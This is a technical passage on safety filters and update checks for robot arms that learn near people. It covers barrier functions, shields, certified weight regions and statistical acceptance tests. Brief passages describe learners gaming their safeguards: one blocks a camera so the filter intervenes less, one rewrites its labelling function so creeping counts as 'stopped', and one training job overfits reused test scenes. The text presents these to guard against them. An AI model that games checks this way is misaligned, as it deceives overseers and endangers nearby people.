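At a gap of 1.0 m and a speed of 0.5 m/s, $B$ is 0.54 m. With $\alpha = 5$ per second the arm may still accelerate at up to 0.56 m/s², but with $\alpha = 2$ it must already brake at almost 1 m/s². Both settings are safe, but the lower value makes the arm much slower. At $B = 0$ the acceleration limit is −2 m/s² for any $\alpha$, which is the brakes' maximum, so a safe action always exists.

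Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a safety margin for each state, assuming the robot acts as well as it can and the person moves in the worst way. For the bench arm, this margin is the gap left when the arm comes to rest after full braking, which is $B$ again. Other robots rarely have such a formula, so a program has to compute the margin on a grid. According to *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025), the analysis also yields a controller that steers the robot away from danger by maximising the margin. A simple filter lets the policy act until the margin is nearly zero, then switches to that controller.

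A grid with 100 values per variable would need $10^{28}$ cells to cover the seven positions and seven speeds of a seven-joint arm. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes exact computation as impractical for detailed humanoid models because the grid would be too large.

Predictive filters avoid computing the whole safe set by checking one plan at a time. The shield of Thumm and colleagues takes the next short piece of the intended movement and adds a complete braking manoeuvre. It then computes one region containing all the space the robot could occupy during this plan and another containing all the space a nearby person could reach. If the regions don't overlap, the robot executes the short piece and the cycle repeats. Otherwise it executes the braking manoeuvre from the previous cycle, which the shield has already checked. A robot that starts at rest therefore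 always has a verified way to stop. Because the plan is a path through space, the filter can also distinguish an arm moving past the person from one moving towards them. Other predictive filters use optimisation to find the action closest to the intended one that still leaves a safe plan.

Simplex, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), is the oldest and simplest of these designs. A complicated controller runs the machine, and switching logic transfers control to a simple backup before the machine leaves the region from which the backup can recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the control laws of the older 747. For the arm, the backup could be the brake. A basic Simplex switch would then stop the arm when it received the command of 0.9 m/s, although 0.77 m/s would have been safe.

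### Choosing a design

| Design | What it needs | What it does to an unsafe command | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical shield | A finite model of states and actions | Replaces it with a permitted action | Coarse, or too many states |
| Control barrier function | A valid $B$ and the equations of motion | Changes it as little as possible | $B$ is hard to find, and the robot may leave its usual path |
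| Hamilton-Jacobi filter | The margin for every state | Takes over near the boundary | Feasible only with few state variables |
| Predictive filter | A stopping plan and fast checks | Falls back on the last verified plan | Depends on a reachable safe state |
| Simplex | A trusted backup and a region where it works | Hands over to the backup | Abrupt, often overcautious |

An arm bolted to a bench can stop and stay stopped, so a predictive filter that relies on braking is the natural choice. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) finds that designers working with robot arms often exploit the arm's geometry and braking manoeuvres instead of applying general-purpose safety tools directly. They can also add a logical shield to enforce rules such as the reset after an emergency stop.

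A humanoid can't rely on braking in the same way. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* treats stopping as reaching a safe final state without failing on the way. The filter must then intervene while the robot can still reach such a state safely, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

### Learning and working near people

With the filter, a robot can train near people before its policy is safe. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) tested this in simulation with a shield around a learning agent. The shield guarantees that the arm stops completely before a person can reach it, provided no part of the person's body moves faster than an assumed limit, such as 1.6 m/s. It also helped the agent learn by preventing collisions that would have ended the episode.

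The shield ran much more often than the agent chose actions. Thumm and Althoff turned each action into a goal and checked the movement towards it each time the shield ran, so the robot could continue until it had to stop. A filter that approved a whole half-second action at once would have to assume that the robot couldn't react to the person during that time.

Thumm and colleagues later tested how much the choice of constraint affects productivity. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They then simulated an arm moving back and forth between two places in the same workspace and measured how much of its unrestricted path it completed under each safety method.

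| Safety method | Share of path completed, blunt tool | Proof under the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last safe moment before contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Limit contact energy, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| Limit contact energy, checking whether clamping is possible | 92.6% | Yes |

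The bench arm's filter corresponds to the third row, so a company using it should expect to lose a good deal of working time. On a real arm with people working beside it, stopping before contact gave 55.9% and the best method gave 93.7%, close to the simulated results. This agreement matters because the original recordings were of people beside a stationary robot, who might have moved differently around a moving one.

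The gain in the last rows comes partly from a weaker guarantee. The robot may touch people, and the proof assumes that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact, so someone who swings a hand into the arm can be hit harder than the calculation allows. Thumm and colleagues also measured the force of clamping contacts five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none exceeded its limit. These 100 measurements help check the contact model, but by the zero-failure rule they are, on their own, still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. The arm in this study followed a scripted path, so the evidence about learning comes from the 2022 simulations.

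### Proved limits on exploration

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, obtain the restriction from a computer-checked proof. Their example is a car approaching an obstacle. The car is at position $p$ and the obstacle at $o$. The car may accelerate only if

$$o - p > Tv + \frac{(A+d)T^2}{2} + \frac{\big(v + (A+d)T\big)^2}{2(B-d)},$$

where $A$ is its acceleration, $B$ here its braking rate, $T$ the reaction time and $d$ the largest disturbance. The right-hand side is the distance the car covers if it accelerates for the full reaction time and then brakes. It resembles $S(v)$, except that the obstacle doesn't walk and the car can still gain speed before it reacts.

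The theorem prover KeYmaera X verifies the proof that this rule prevents a collision and turns the model into two runtime checks. The first determines which actions the proof permits, and the second compares the last observed movement with the equations of motion. While the movement fits the equations, the learner can choose only among permitted actions. Fulton and Platzer prove that any policy learned this way stays safe as long as the equations are accurate.

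If the observed movement doesn't fit the model, the algorithm lets the learner try any action. A refined version rewards the learner for returning the system to where the model is accurate, which happened quickly in the experiments. Lifting the restriction is reasonable because a proof from a wrong model no longer identifies the safe actions, but it would be a bad rule for the bench arm. A person running at 3 m/s would contradict the model, and the learner would then be free to accelerate when that is most dangerous. The arm should brake instead, even though the proof no longer guarantees that braking will be enough.

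In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hunt, Fulton and colleagues extended the method to policies that act on images. An object detector finds the positions that matter for safety, and the proved rule uses them to restrict the policy's actions. The policy can be any network that takes images as input, but the safety guarantee depends on the detector. According to Markgraf and colleagues, Hunt and colleagues treat the filter as part of the learner's environment, which leaves the learning algorithm and its theoretical guarantees unchanged.

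All of these methods need a good model before learning starts. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues proposed a way to improve the model safely in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a range of uncertainty. The robot starts with a controller that is known to be safe in a small region. It tries actions whose effects are uncertain, but only if every outcome within the range leaves it able to return to that region. The new data narrow the range, which allows the region to grow. They demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum.

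For the bench arm, such a method could learn the braking rate. Suppose the engineer first assumes 1.5 m/s², and braking tests in an empty cell then support a cautious estimate of 1.8 m/s². The stopping distance at 1 m/s falls from 1.66 m to 1.43 m, but the guarantee now holds only with high probability, and only if the real robot behaves as smoothly as the Gaussian process assumes. Each new estimate of the braking rate also changes a safety limit in the filter, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other change to the filter.

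### Filters around large learned policies

A filter doesn't have to analyse the network, so it also works with policies far too large to verify. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) applied a predictive filter to diffusion policies and to SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model, on a real seven-joint arm. The filter can slow or stop the arm but never moves it off the path the policy planned. Each result below comes from 30 runs.

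| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with filter | Time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks beside a moving hand, diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Take a block from a hand, diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Take a block from a hand, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Bring a fork to a printed face, diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% |

The runs with the filter had no violations, while every unfiltered run had at least one, including those that completed the task. A violation means that a collision above the permitted energy was possible, so the last column doesn't count actual collisions.

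How the filter intervenes mattered a lot. On the sorting task, the policy succeeded in only 43% of runs with a control barrier filter, against 80% with the path-preserving filter. The barrier filter often pushed the arm sideways into positions missing from the training data, and the policy couldn't recover. This comparison was on one task, and a policy trained with a barrier filter might do better. Römer and colleagues also gave their policies no direct information about speed, so that a slow-moving arm would not produce inputs unlike those in the training data.

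Their simulations show a drop in success that doesn't appear in the hardware table. Converting the original controller to the form that the filter requires lowered average success from 91% to 70%, mostly because of one task, before the filter had intervened at all. With the filter active, average success was 69% or 72%, depending on the constraint, so the interventions themselves had little effect. The policies in these experiments were fixed, so the success rates may not carry over to a policy that retrains every night, although the safety proof does.

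Other groups have used control barrier functions to filter the actions of large policies. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one filtering layer that prevents a vision-language-action model's actions from causing collisions, and another that enforces rules about the meaning of a scene. Neither layer changes the underlying policy.

### How filters fail

Sometimes no admissible action is left. An arm moving at 0.77 m/s needs 1.0 m to stop, so if somebody steps out from behind a cabinet 30 cm away, no command can meet the condition. The optimisation then has no solution, and some solvers return an error instead of an action. Markgraf and colleagues define their filter only for states in which a safe action exists. The engineer has to decide in advance what the arm does in other states, normally full braking, and log every time this happens. Even one such event shows that the robot left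 the safe set, so either an assumption was wrong or the filter has a fault.

When safety constraints are too cautious, the arm stands still and tasks time out. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for learning beside people, found stopping before every contact too restrictive for handovers. It offers a mode that slows the arm to 5 mm/s before contact. This permits handovers, but covering the last 16 cm at that speed would take 32 seconds. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a learned filter kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag by preventing it from lifting the bag. Caution can also distort learning. If the filter slows the arm only when the camera detects a person, a learner rewarded for quick successes may come to prefer positions in which the arm blocks the camera's view.

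A learned safety filter can resemble a proved one without having a proof. In *ConBaT*, Meng, Vemprala and colleagues (2023) train a network to score how safe a state is, using recorded runs labelled safe or unsafe. They train it to satisfy the conditions for a control barrier function only on the recorded states, and expect those conditions to hold "in most cases". The method lowered collision rates in two driving simulations. A learned filter may be the best option available for hazards such as spilling, where nobody can write down the equations. Such a filter fails by giving a high safety score just before an accident. According to *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, one cause is a training signal that only separates failure from non-failure, which may leave the filter unable to distinguish less safe actions until the last moment.

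A policy can also come to rely on the filter. At a gap of 1.0 m, the bench arm executes 0.77 m/s whether the policy proposes 0.9 or 3 m/s. Both proposals earn the same reward, so the reward does not steer the policy away from proposing 3 m/s. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If someone later runs the policy with the filter switched off, or on an arm with a looser filter, the arm may move at 3 m/s.

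The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction. At 1 per m/s, the penalty is 0.13 for the proposal of 0.9 and 2.23 for the proposal of 3, which pushes the learner's proposals towards the limit. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with proportional penalties often performed better than agents with constant penalties or none. They also cite a quadrotor experiment that confirmed this.

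Some systems build the filter into the network as its last layer, so that training can account for it directly. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm in this arrangement than when the filter was part of the environment. This is because, when the proposed speed is above the limit, a small change to it doesn't change the executed speed, so the learning signal through the filter is zero. After the researchers added a suitable penalty, the built-in filter could match or beat the other arrangement.

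Corrections can hide a worsening policy for the same reason. If the filter corrects 2% of the arm's commands on Monday and 30% on Friday, the executed movements and the success rate may barely change. The correction rate would also rise if people stood closer to the arm on Friday. To separate the two causes, an engineer can run both days' policies on the same recorded situations and compare the commands they propose.

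### What the learner should record

Published methods differ on whether to store the proposed or the executed action. Thumm and Althoff store the proposed action, which suits a learner that treats the filter as part of its environment, because the record then correctly shows what happens when the policy proposes 0.9 m/s at that gap. Many algorithms also need the probability with which the policy chose its action, and the policy chose the proposed 0.9 m/s rather than the executed 0.77 m/s.

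In Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, the learner records the executed action, which is the same as the proposed action because the restriction applies before the learner chooses. Where the two differ, the executed action is the right one to record, both for learning how the arm moves and for training a robot to imitate its own successful runs. If the policy proposed 0.9 m/s but the arm succeeded at 0.77 m/s, and the log contains only the proposed speed, the next policy will learn to propose a speed at which the arm never succeeded.

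The log should contain the proposed and executed actions, along with the measured state, the limit that applied, the reason for any correction, and the versions of the policy and the filter. The filter's version matters when its limits change. For example, a filter might reduce a proposed speed of 0.9 m/s to its limit of 0.77 m/s at 1.0 m. If a new allowance for sensor error lowers that limit to 0.65 m/s, the old record no longer shows what the arm will do when the policy proposes 0.9 m/s, but it still shows what happens when the arm moves at 0.77 m/s.

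## Checking each policy update before it is used

A safety filter can hold the bench arm to its braking rule whatever the nightly job does to the weights. But some hazards, such as spilling, have no proven filter, and a filter can also hide a policy that gets worse. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) raise this second problem in *SAFEADAPT* as an argument against relying on filters alone. The company may therefore want to check the new policy itself. If the policy passes, it replaces the old one. If it fails, or if the check isn't finished by morning, the arm starts the shift with yesterday's weights.

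| Check | Work for each update | What a pass means | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify again, starting from the old proof | A full verifier run, usually shortened | The new network meets the specification on every input in the range | Small networks with an unchanged architecture |
| Keep the weights inside a certified region | One comparison per weight | The new network has the property proved for the whole region | The region may leave little room to learn |
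| Model-check a skill written as code | One model-checker run per plan | The plan obeys the rules, if its labels are right | Somebody has to trust the labels |
| Test statistically | Fresh trials, often thousands | The version is probably within the limit | Rare failures need too many trials, and errors add up |

### Reusing yesterday's proof

A branch-and-bound verifier can save the tree of splits it makes. If an update changes the policy's weights only slightly, the same splits will probably work again.

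Take the two-neuron network from the earlier proofs, now with adjustable weights:

$$y = w_1\,\text{ReLU}(x) + w_2\,\text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1,$$

and the requirement that $y$ stays at or below 1.5. With both weights at 1, plain intervals failed on the whole range but succeeded after a split at $x = 0$. Suppose training changes the weights to 1.2 and 0.9. A verifier that starts from scratch tries the whole range, gets a bound of 2.1, splits at zero and proves both halves. A verifier that starts from the old tree goes straight to the halves and gets bounds of 1.2 and 0.9, so it computes two bounds instead of three.

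Reusing the old tree can't produce a false proof, because the verifier still computes every bound for the new network. It uses the old tree only to help choose where to split, and a bad choice makes verification slower.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built this into a tool called IVAN, which also removes splits that helped little the first time and tries the most useful ones earlier. In their worked example, verification from scratch takes nine bound computations, plain reuse takes five and IVAN takes three. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as the verifiers of the time on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Its largest single speedup was 43 times.

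The new network must have the same architecture, since the splits refer to particular neurons. The change should also be small. Ugare and colleagues prove that the two trees are identical when the change is below a certain size, and find that the trees stay similar for practical updates such as rounding the weights to fewer bits. Overnight reinforcement learning may change a network more than rounding does.

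*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) reuses other parts of the old proof, including the sets that enclose each layer's outputs. If training changed only the last layer, the engineer keeps the set already proved to contain that layer's inputs and checks whether the new layer maps the whole set to safe outputs. This suits robots that retrain only a small part of a large network. Passing the check proves that the updated network is safe, but a safe network can also fail it if the old sets were too loose.

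Reusing an old proof with a speed-up of 2.4 shortens a ten-hour proof to about four hours, which may determine whether it finishes before the robot's shift. For many policies this makes no practical difference, because current verifiers often check an ACAS Xu property from scratch in two seconds, and a policy with billions of weights has no old proof to reuse.

### Keeping the weights inside a certified region

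Checking a policy only at the end of training can waste a whole night of training, because the policy may fail. The alternative is to prove in advance that every set of weights in some region meets the specification, and keep training inside that region.

In the two-neuron network, only the first neuron is active for positive $x$, so $y = w_1 x$. For negative $x$, only the second is active. The output therefore stays at or below 1.5 exactly when neither weight exceeds 1.5. This holds for every point within 0.5 of (1, 1) in each direction, so the certified box lets each weight range from 0.5 to 1.5. If a training step leads to (1.7, 0.9), the program moves each weight to the nearest permitted value and continues from (1.5, 0.9). This is called projection, and for a box it takes one comparison per weight.

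The box also excludes safe weights. At (0.3, 1.0) the output never exceeds 1, but projection would move the weights to (0.5, 1.0). Each weight could be any number up to 1.5, including a negative one, so the safe set is infinitely large, while the box has an area of 1. Setting separate lower and upper limits for each weight would recover some of the excluded safe weights.

In deeper networks, no box fits the safe region well. If a signal passes through two positive weights in turn, the safe condition might be $w_1 w_2 \le 1.5$, which has a curved boundary. If a box has the same upper limit for both weights, that limit can be at most $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$, so the box excludes (1.6, 0.9), which is safe because its product is 1.44.

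Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute such boxes for networks with many weights. Their program enlarges the box by gradient ascent and raises a penalty whenever the worst case inside the box breaks the specification. It finds the worst case using interval bounds, with ranges for the weights instead of the inputs. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once. The program stops growing the box early and saves several versions, because the largest box had gained most of its size from weights that hardly affect the output and wasn't the best one for later learning.

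In one experiment, a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer learned handwritten digits two at a time. The certificate guaranteed a minimum accuracy on the earlier digits as long as later training stayed inside the box. Average accuracy was competitive with methods that give no guarantee, though in the harder settings it fell as the number of tasks grew.

The larger experiments show that the method is still far from handling a robot's full policy. For a pretrained ResNet18 image network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only the last linear layer after the first task. For language tasks, they certified a linear layer on top of frozen models. Interval bounds get looser with every layer, so the early layers of a deep network get such small ranges that they are effectively frozen.

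A small sample of data from the next task greatly improves accuracy on that task. On the digits, a box computed without guidance allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. When the program used a sample of future data to decide which weights should stay free, and froze the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%. For the bench arm, today's log could serve as the sample for tonight's training.

These certificates concern average accuracy, however. A guarantee of 90% accuracy on old examples would allow the arm to ignore one person in ten.

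### A certified region for a policy

Anisimov and colleagues apply the same kind of box to reinforcement learning, and they require a safe action in every relevant state instead of a good average. The procedure has four steps:

1. An engineer supplies a rule that marks an action as unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. For the bench arm, the rule could mark everything except braking whenever $g < S(v)$.
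2. A program lists every state with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe actions there.
3. It computes a large box around the current weights in which the policy's preferred action is safe in every listed state.
4. Training proceeds as usual, but the program projects the weights back into the box after each step.

The third step needs a condition that a gradient method can work with. The policy gives each action a probability and prefers the highest. Suppose a state has two safe actions. If their total probability is above 2/3, at least one has more than 1/3, and the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the preferred action is safe. With $M$ safe actions the threshold is

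$$\frac{M}{1+M}.$$

The program uses the largest $M$ in the list for all states, which is stricter than necessary. For example, if a policy gives its one safe action a probability of 25% and each of four unsafe actions 18.75%, the safe action is the most likely one, but its probability is still below the threshold of 1/2.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid without falling into holes. The policy had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. It learned one layout, then trained on a second with the holes in different places. The table shows averages over ten runs.

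| Training on the second layout | Old layout: listed states with a safe action | Old layout: episodes without a fall | Second layout: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without constraint | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| With a penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Inside the certified box | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Partial scores can be misleading. The policy in the first row was still safe in 88% of the critical states, but it fell into a hole in nine out of ten episodes because the agent has to pass through several such states on the way. The penalty in the second row reduced forgetting, but a strong enough reward could override it.

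The box preserves the policy's safety but not necessarily its performance on the old task. In the second game, where an agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, the constrained policy earned 0.91 on its old task after retraining, down from 1.96. The box can also hinder learning. On an 8 × 8 lake, the constrained policy succeeded on the new layout in 88% of runs, compared with 100% without the constraint.

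The guarantee covers only the old layout, so the agent may fall into the new holes while it learns. This matters less for the bench arm, because its braking rule is the same every night, but a new tool or a heavier load would require new labels and a new box.

It also covers only the preferred action. A learner that explores picks actions at random according to their probabilities, and a policy can meet the threshold of 1/2 while putting almost half of its probability on unsafe actions. A robot arm that explores near people therefore still needs a filter.

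Finally, the program must be able to list the states. For the bench arm, gaps up to 3 m in steps of 1 cm and speeds up to 1 m/s in steps of 1 cm/s give 30,000 combinations, which a computer can handle. To cover the values between the grid points, the engineer would need bounds over each grid cell as well as over the weights. If the policy takes camera images, the program can't make such a list.

### Checking skills that a language model writes

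Some robots improve by rewriting short programs, which an engineer can check with a model checker. *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) does this for a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot and a quadcopter with PX4 flight software. It changes a written skill, such as "find an object", and leaves the language models' weights unchanged. Each skill contains fixed safety rules, a rule for its own goal, a template for plans and a labelling function. The labelling function is code that determines which facts hold at each step, such as whether the robot sees a person or has stopped.

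Each round starts with a check that the goal doesn't contradict the safety rules. At first, 89% of the generated skills passed, and 97% passed after one correction. A second language model then uses the skill to write a plan, and a program turns the plan into a transition system for the model checker NuSMV. If NuSMV finds a sequence of steps that breaks a rule, the program states that rule in words, for example that the robot must stop at the step after it sees a person. The first language model then rewrites the skill.

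Yang and colleagues used 11 rules, such as a speed below 0.5 for the Jackal and an altitude below 10 m for the quadcopter. They report 97.2% compliance as their main result and 96.6% in the comparison with other planners. Improving a skill took fewer than 100 samples and under 20 minutes. On previously unseen task prompts, compliance ranged from 92% to 100%, and the robots completed 80% to 96% of the tasks.

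These percentages count individual rules, so if a plan has to obey five rules, 97.2% compliance could mean that 14% of plans break one. A company that runs only the plans that pass the model checker would reject those, so the compliance rate mainly affects how often the robot has to plan again. Safety depends on whether the plans that pass are really safe.

That depends on the labelling function, which a language model writes and nobody verifies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake there can invalidate the guarantee. In their loop, the language model may also rewrite the labelling function along with the rest of the skill. It could remove a violation by counting 0.1 m/s as "stopped", and the model checker would then pass a plan in which the robot creeps towards a person. An engineer can prevent this by adding the labelling function to the list of things the learner may not alter.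 The method also assumes that skills run one at a time, so it doesn't cover a robot that hands over a cup while its base is driving.

### Accepting an update on statistical evidence

If nobody can prove anything about the new version, the company can still demand strong evidence before accepting it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed this approach for reinforcement learning in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). Thomas, da Silva and colleagues generalised it in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019) and called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. If $a(D)$ is the policy that algorithm $a$ returns from data $D$, and $g$ is positive for undesirable behaviour, the algorithm must guarantee that

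$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to compute a cautious bound on how badly that policy might behave. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the robot keeps its old policy. Returning "no solution found" always counts as acceptable, so an algorithm that never accepts a candidate still satisfies the Seldonian definition. The company has to measure separately how often good updates are accepted.

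For a rate between 0 and 1, one way to compute the bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also use. With $N$ independent trials and an error probability $\delta$, the true rate is at most

$$\text{observed rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Suppose the owner wants the filter to correct the new policy in at most 5% of approaches, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 fresh approaches, the square root is 3.9 percentage points, so the new policy passes only if the filter corrected it in at most 1.1% of them. After 10,000 approaches, the limit rises to 3.8%.

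This works for corrections and dropped cups, but not for serious injuries. The bench arm's target is one dangerous failure in 50 million approaches, so even under the zero-failure rule, each version would need 150 million approaches without a dangerous failure.

The old policy's logs can replace some of the new trials. The usual method, importance sampling, weights each logged run by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to choose the same actions. If the new policy is 10% more likely to do so at each of 50 steps, the weight is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, so one logged run counts as much as 117 ordinary ones and the estimate becomes very unreliable. The logs also contain no information about actions that the old policy never took. For example, if the old policy never approached at 0.9 m/s, reweighting its logs cannot show what happens at that speed.

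### Adding up the risk over many updates

A Seldonian test limits the risk of one decision. Let $\delta_k$ now be the probability that the check accepts an unsafe version at update $k$. With $\delta_k = 5\%$ every night, a company could accept 18 unsafe versions a year on average. With $\delta_k = 10^{-4}$, the chance of accepting at least one in 365 updates is at most

$$365 \times 10^{-4} = 3.65\%.$$

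After ten years the bound is 36.5%, and it keeps growing for as long as the arm keeps learning.

A shrinking schedule stops the growth. If the owner accepts a total risk $\delta$ over the whole life of the arm, the company can set

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, neighbouring terms cancel and the sum never exceeds $\delta$, however many updates there are. If $\delta$ is 1%, the first update gets 0.5%, the second 0.17% and the 365th about 7.5 in 100 million.

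The number of trials grows only with $\ln(1/\delta_k)$, which is 5.3 for the first update and 16.4 for the 365th, so the company needs about three times as many trials for the 365th update to get the same precision. If it knows that it will retire the arm after 365 updates, it can allow each one 1/365 of the total.

Every candidate tested counts as an update here, including those that fail. If the job produces 20 unsafe candidates in a night and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

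A sound proof adds nothing to the total risk as long as its model is right, but proofs that share a model also share its mistakes. If the arm's brakes are weaker than the engineer assumed, every nightly proof for a year can be valid for the model and still wrong about the real arm.

### Why a test set wears out

All of these bounds assume that the company chooses the policy before the test cases. Suppose it keeps 300 recorded scenes and checks in each whether the new policy brakes when it should. If the policy passes all 300, the zero-failure rule puts its failure rate below 1%. Now suppose a policy fails in 5% of all scenes, including 15 of the 300. If the nightly job trains the policy on those 15 and it learns little else from them, it will pass all 300 the next time. The rule will still give a bound of 1%, but the true failure rate will be close to 5%.

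Hiding the scenes from the job isn't quite enough, because it still gets some information about them from the test results, even if it learns only whether each version passed. The number of possible pass/fail histories doubles with each test, and each history may lead to a different next candidate, so over 365 nights the test has to be reliable for up to $2^{365}$ candidates. Dividing a 5% risk equally among them raises the logarithm from 3 to 256, so the company would need about 25,600 scenes instead of 300 for the same bound.

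That is still less than collecting a new test set every night, but it fails as soon as someone gives the job a list of the scenes that went wrong. If the company collects new scenes each night, it can examine the failures and fix them, as long as it never tests on those scenes again.

Alternatively, the company can certify a region of policies by testing a worst-case bound over the whole box, so that a single result covers every policy inside. The nightly job can then try any number of versions within the box without invalidating the test. The company must not have used the test scenes to choose the box, and the scenes must still represent what the arm encounters. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that their statistical guarantee requires independent samples from the same distribution.

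### The claim that only verification can keep up

In the single-author preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that no classifier can keep an endlessly improving system safe, but that a simple check on the weights can. Scrivens requires both that the risks $\delta_n$ of accepting an unsafe update have a finite sum, as in the shrinking schedule, and that the probabilities $\text{TPR}_n$ of accepting a safe update have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops.

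The theorem says that a classifier can't satisfy both, under these conditions:

- The risk shrinks at least as fast as $c/n^p$ for some $p > 1$.
- Safe and unsafe updates overlap in the features that the classifier sees, so that no feature values belong to safe updates alone.
- The overlap is substantial enough that a certain measure of the difference between the two groups, the Rényi divergence of an order above $p/(p-1)$, is finite.
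- The two distributions stay the same from one update to the next.
- The weights vary continuously.

The proof rests on a standard inequality,

$$\text{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on the overlap. If $\delta_n = 1/n^2$ and $\beta = 0.75$, then $\text{TPR}_n$ is at most $C/n^{1.5}$. These terms add up to about $2.6\,C$, so the classifier accepts only a limited number of good updates in total, even if the system runs forever. Scrivens notes an exception for schedules that shrink more slowly, such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$.

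For a finite number of updates $N$ and a total risk $B$, Scrivens gives a ceiling on the good updates that a classifier can accept. When the classifier's scores follow normal distributions, it is

$$N \cdot \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Delta$ is the distance between the average scores of safe and unsafe updates, in standard deviations. For the bench arm, with 365 updates and a total risk of 1%, the ceiling is about 0.4 good updates a year if $\Delta = 1$. If $\Delta = 4$, it is nearly 180. The practical conclusion therefore depends on how well the evidence separates safe versions from unsafe ones.

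The companion preprint, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), measured a separation below 0.1. But its classifiers had to predict safety from the weights or summaries of them, without any data on how the policy drove. A company that runs the new version for thousands of trials has much better evidence, and it can collect more each time. The theorem assumes that the evidence stays equally informative, so it doesn't rule out a statistical test that uses more trials as the schedule shrinks.

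### What the distance check proves

Scrivens's alternative accepts new weights $\theta$ if they are close enough to weights $\theta_0$ that are known to be safe:

$$\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert < r, \qquad r = \frac{m}{L}.$$

$m$ is the safety margin, the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle under $\theta_0$. $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the weights. A change smaller than $r$ shifts the path by less than $m$, so the robot still misses every obstacle. The weights less than $r$ away from $\theta_0$ therefore form another certified parameter region, which is a ball instead of a box.

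The argument is correct, but the margin comes from a finite number of simulated runs. In the main experiment, a simulated robot moved among three round obstacles between 100 fixed pairs of start and target points. The proof covers only those 100 journeys. If they were a random sample, the zero-failure rule would still allow failures on about 3% of new journeys. Even that figure is too optimistic, because Scrivens picked the controller with the best margin from 5,000 random ones, which is the same mistake as reusing test data.

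In three standard simulated tasks, "safe" mostly meant reaching a reward threshold, and none of the thresholds concerned collisions. A two-jointed arm counted as safe if its average reward was at least −20, and a swimming robot if it earned at least 30. For a running robot, the threshold was the 70th percentile of the rewards that random controllers earned.

The provable radius also shrinks quickly as the controller grows:

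| Weights in the controller | Provable radius | Average change per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.0090 | 0.001 |
| 240 | 0.0021 | 0.00014 |
| 2,688 | 0.00017 | 0.000003 |
| 17,408 | 0.00003 | 0.0000002 |

The last column is the radius divided by the square root of the number of weights, which is how much each weight may change if all of them change by the same amount. In the last row, this is only about two rounding steps for a weight just above 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Even a controller with 17,408 weights, which is tiny by current standards, can learn almost nothing within its permitted radius.

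To get further, Scrivens moves to the edge of the ball, measures the margin there and draws a new ball. Moving through ten balls in a row improved the obstacle-avoiding robot's score by 10.4%. For these runs, Scrivens estimated $L$ from sampled changes and multiplied the estimate by 2.5, so the larger radii aren't proven. In one of five repetitions with a simulated arm and obstacles, the check accepted 6 unsafe controllers among 400.

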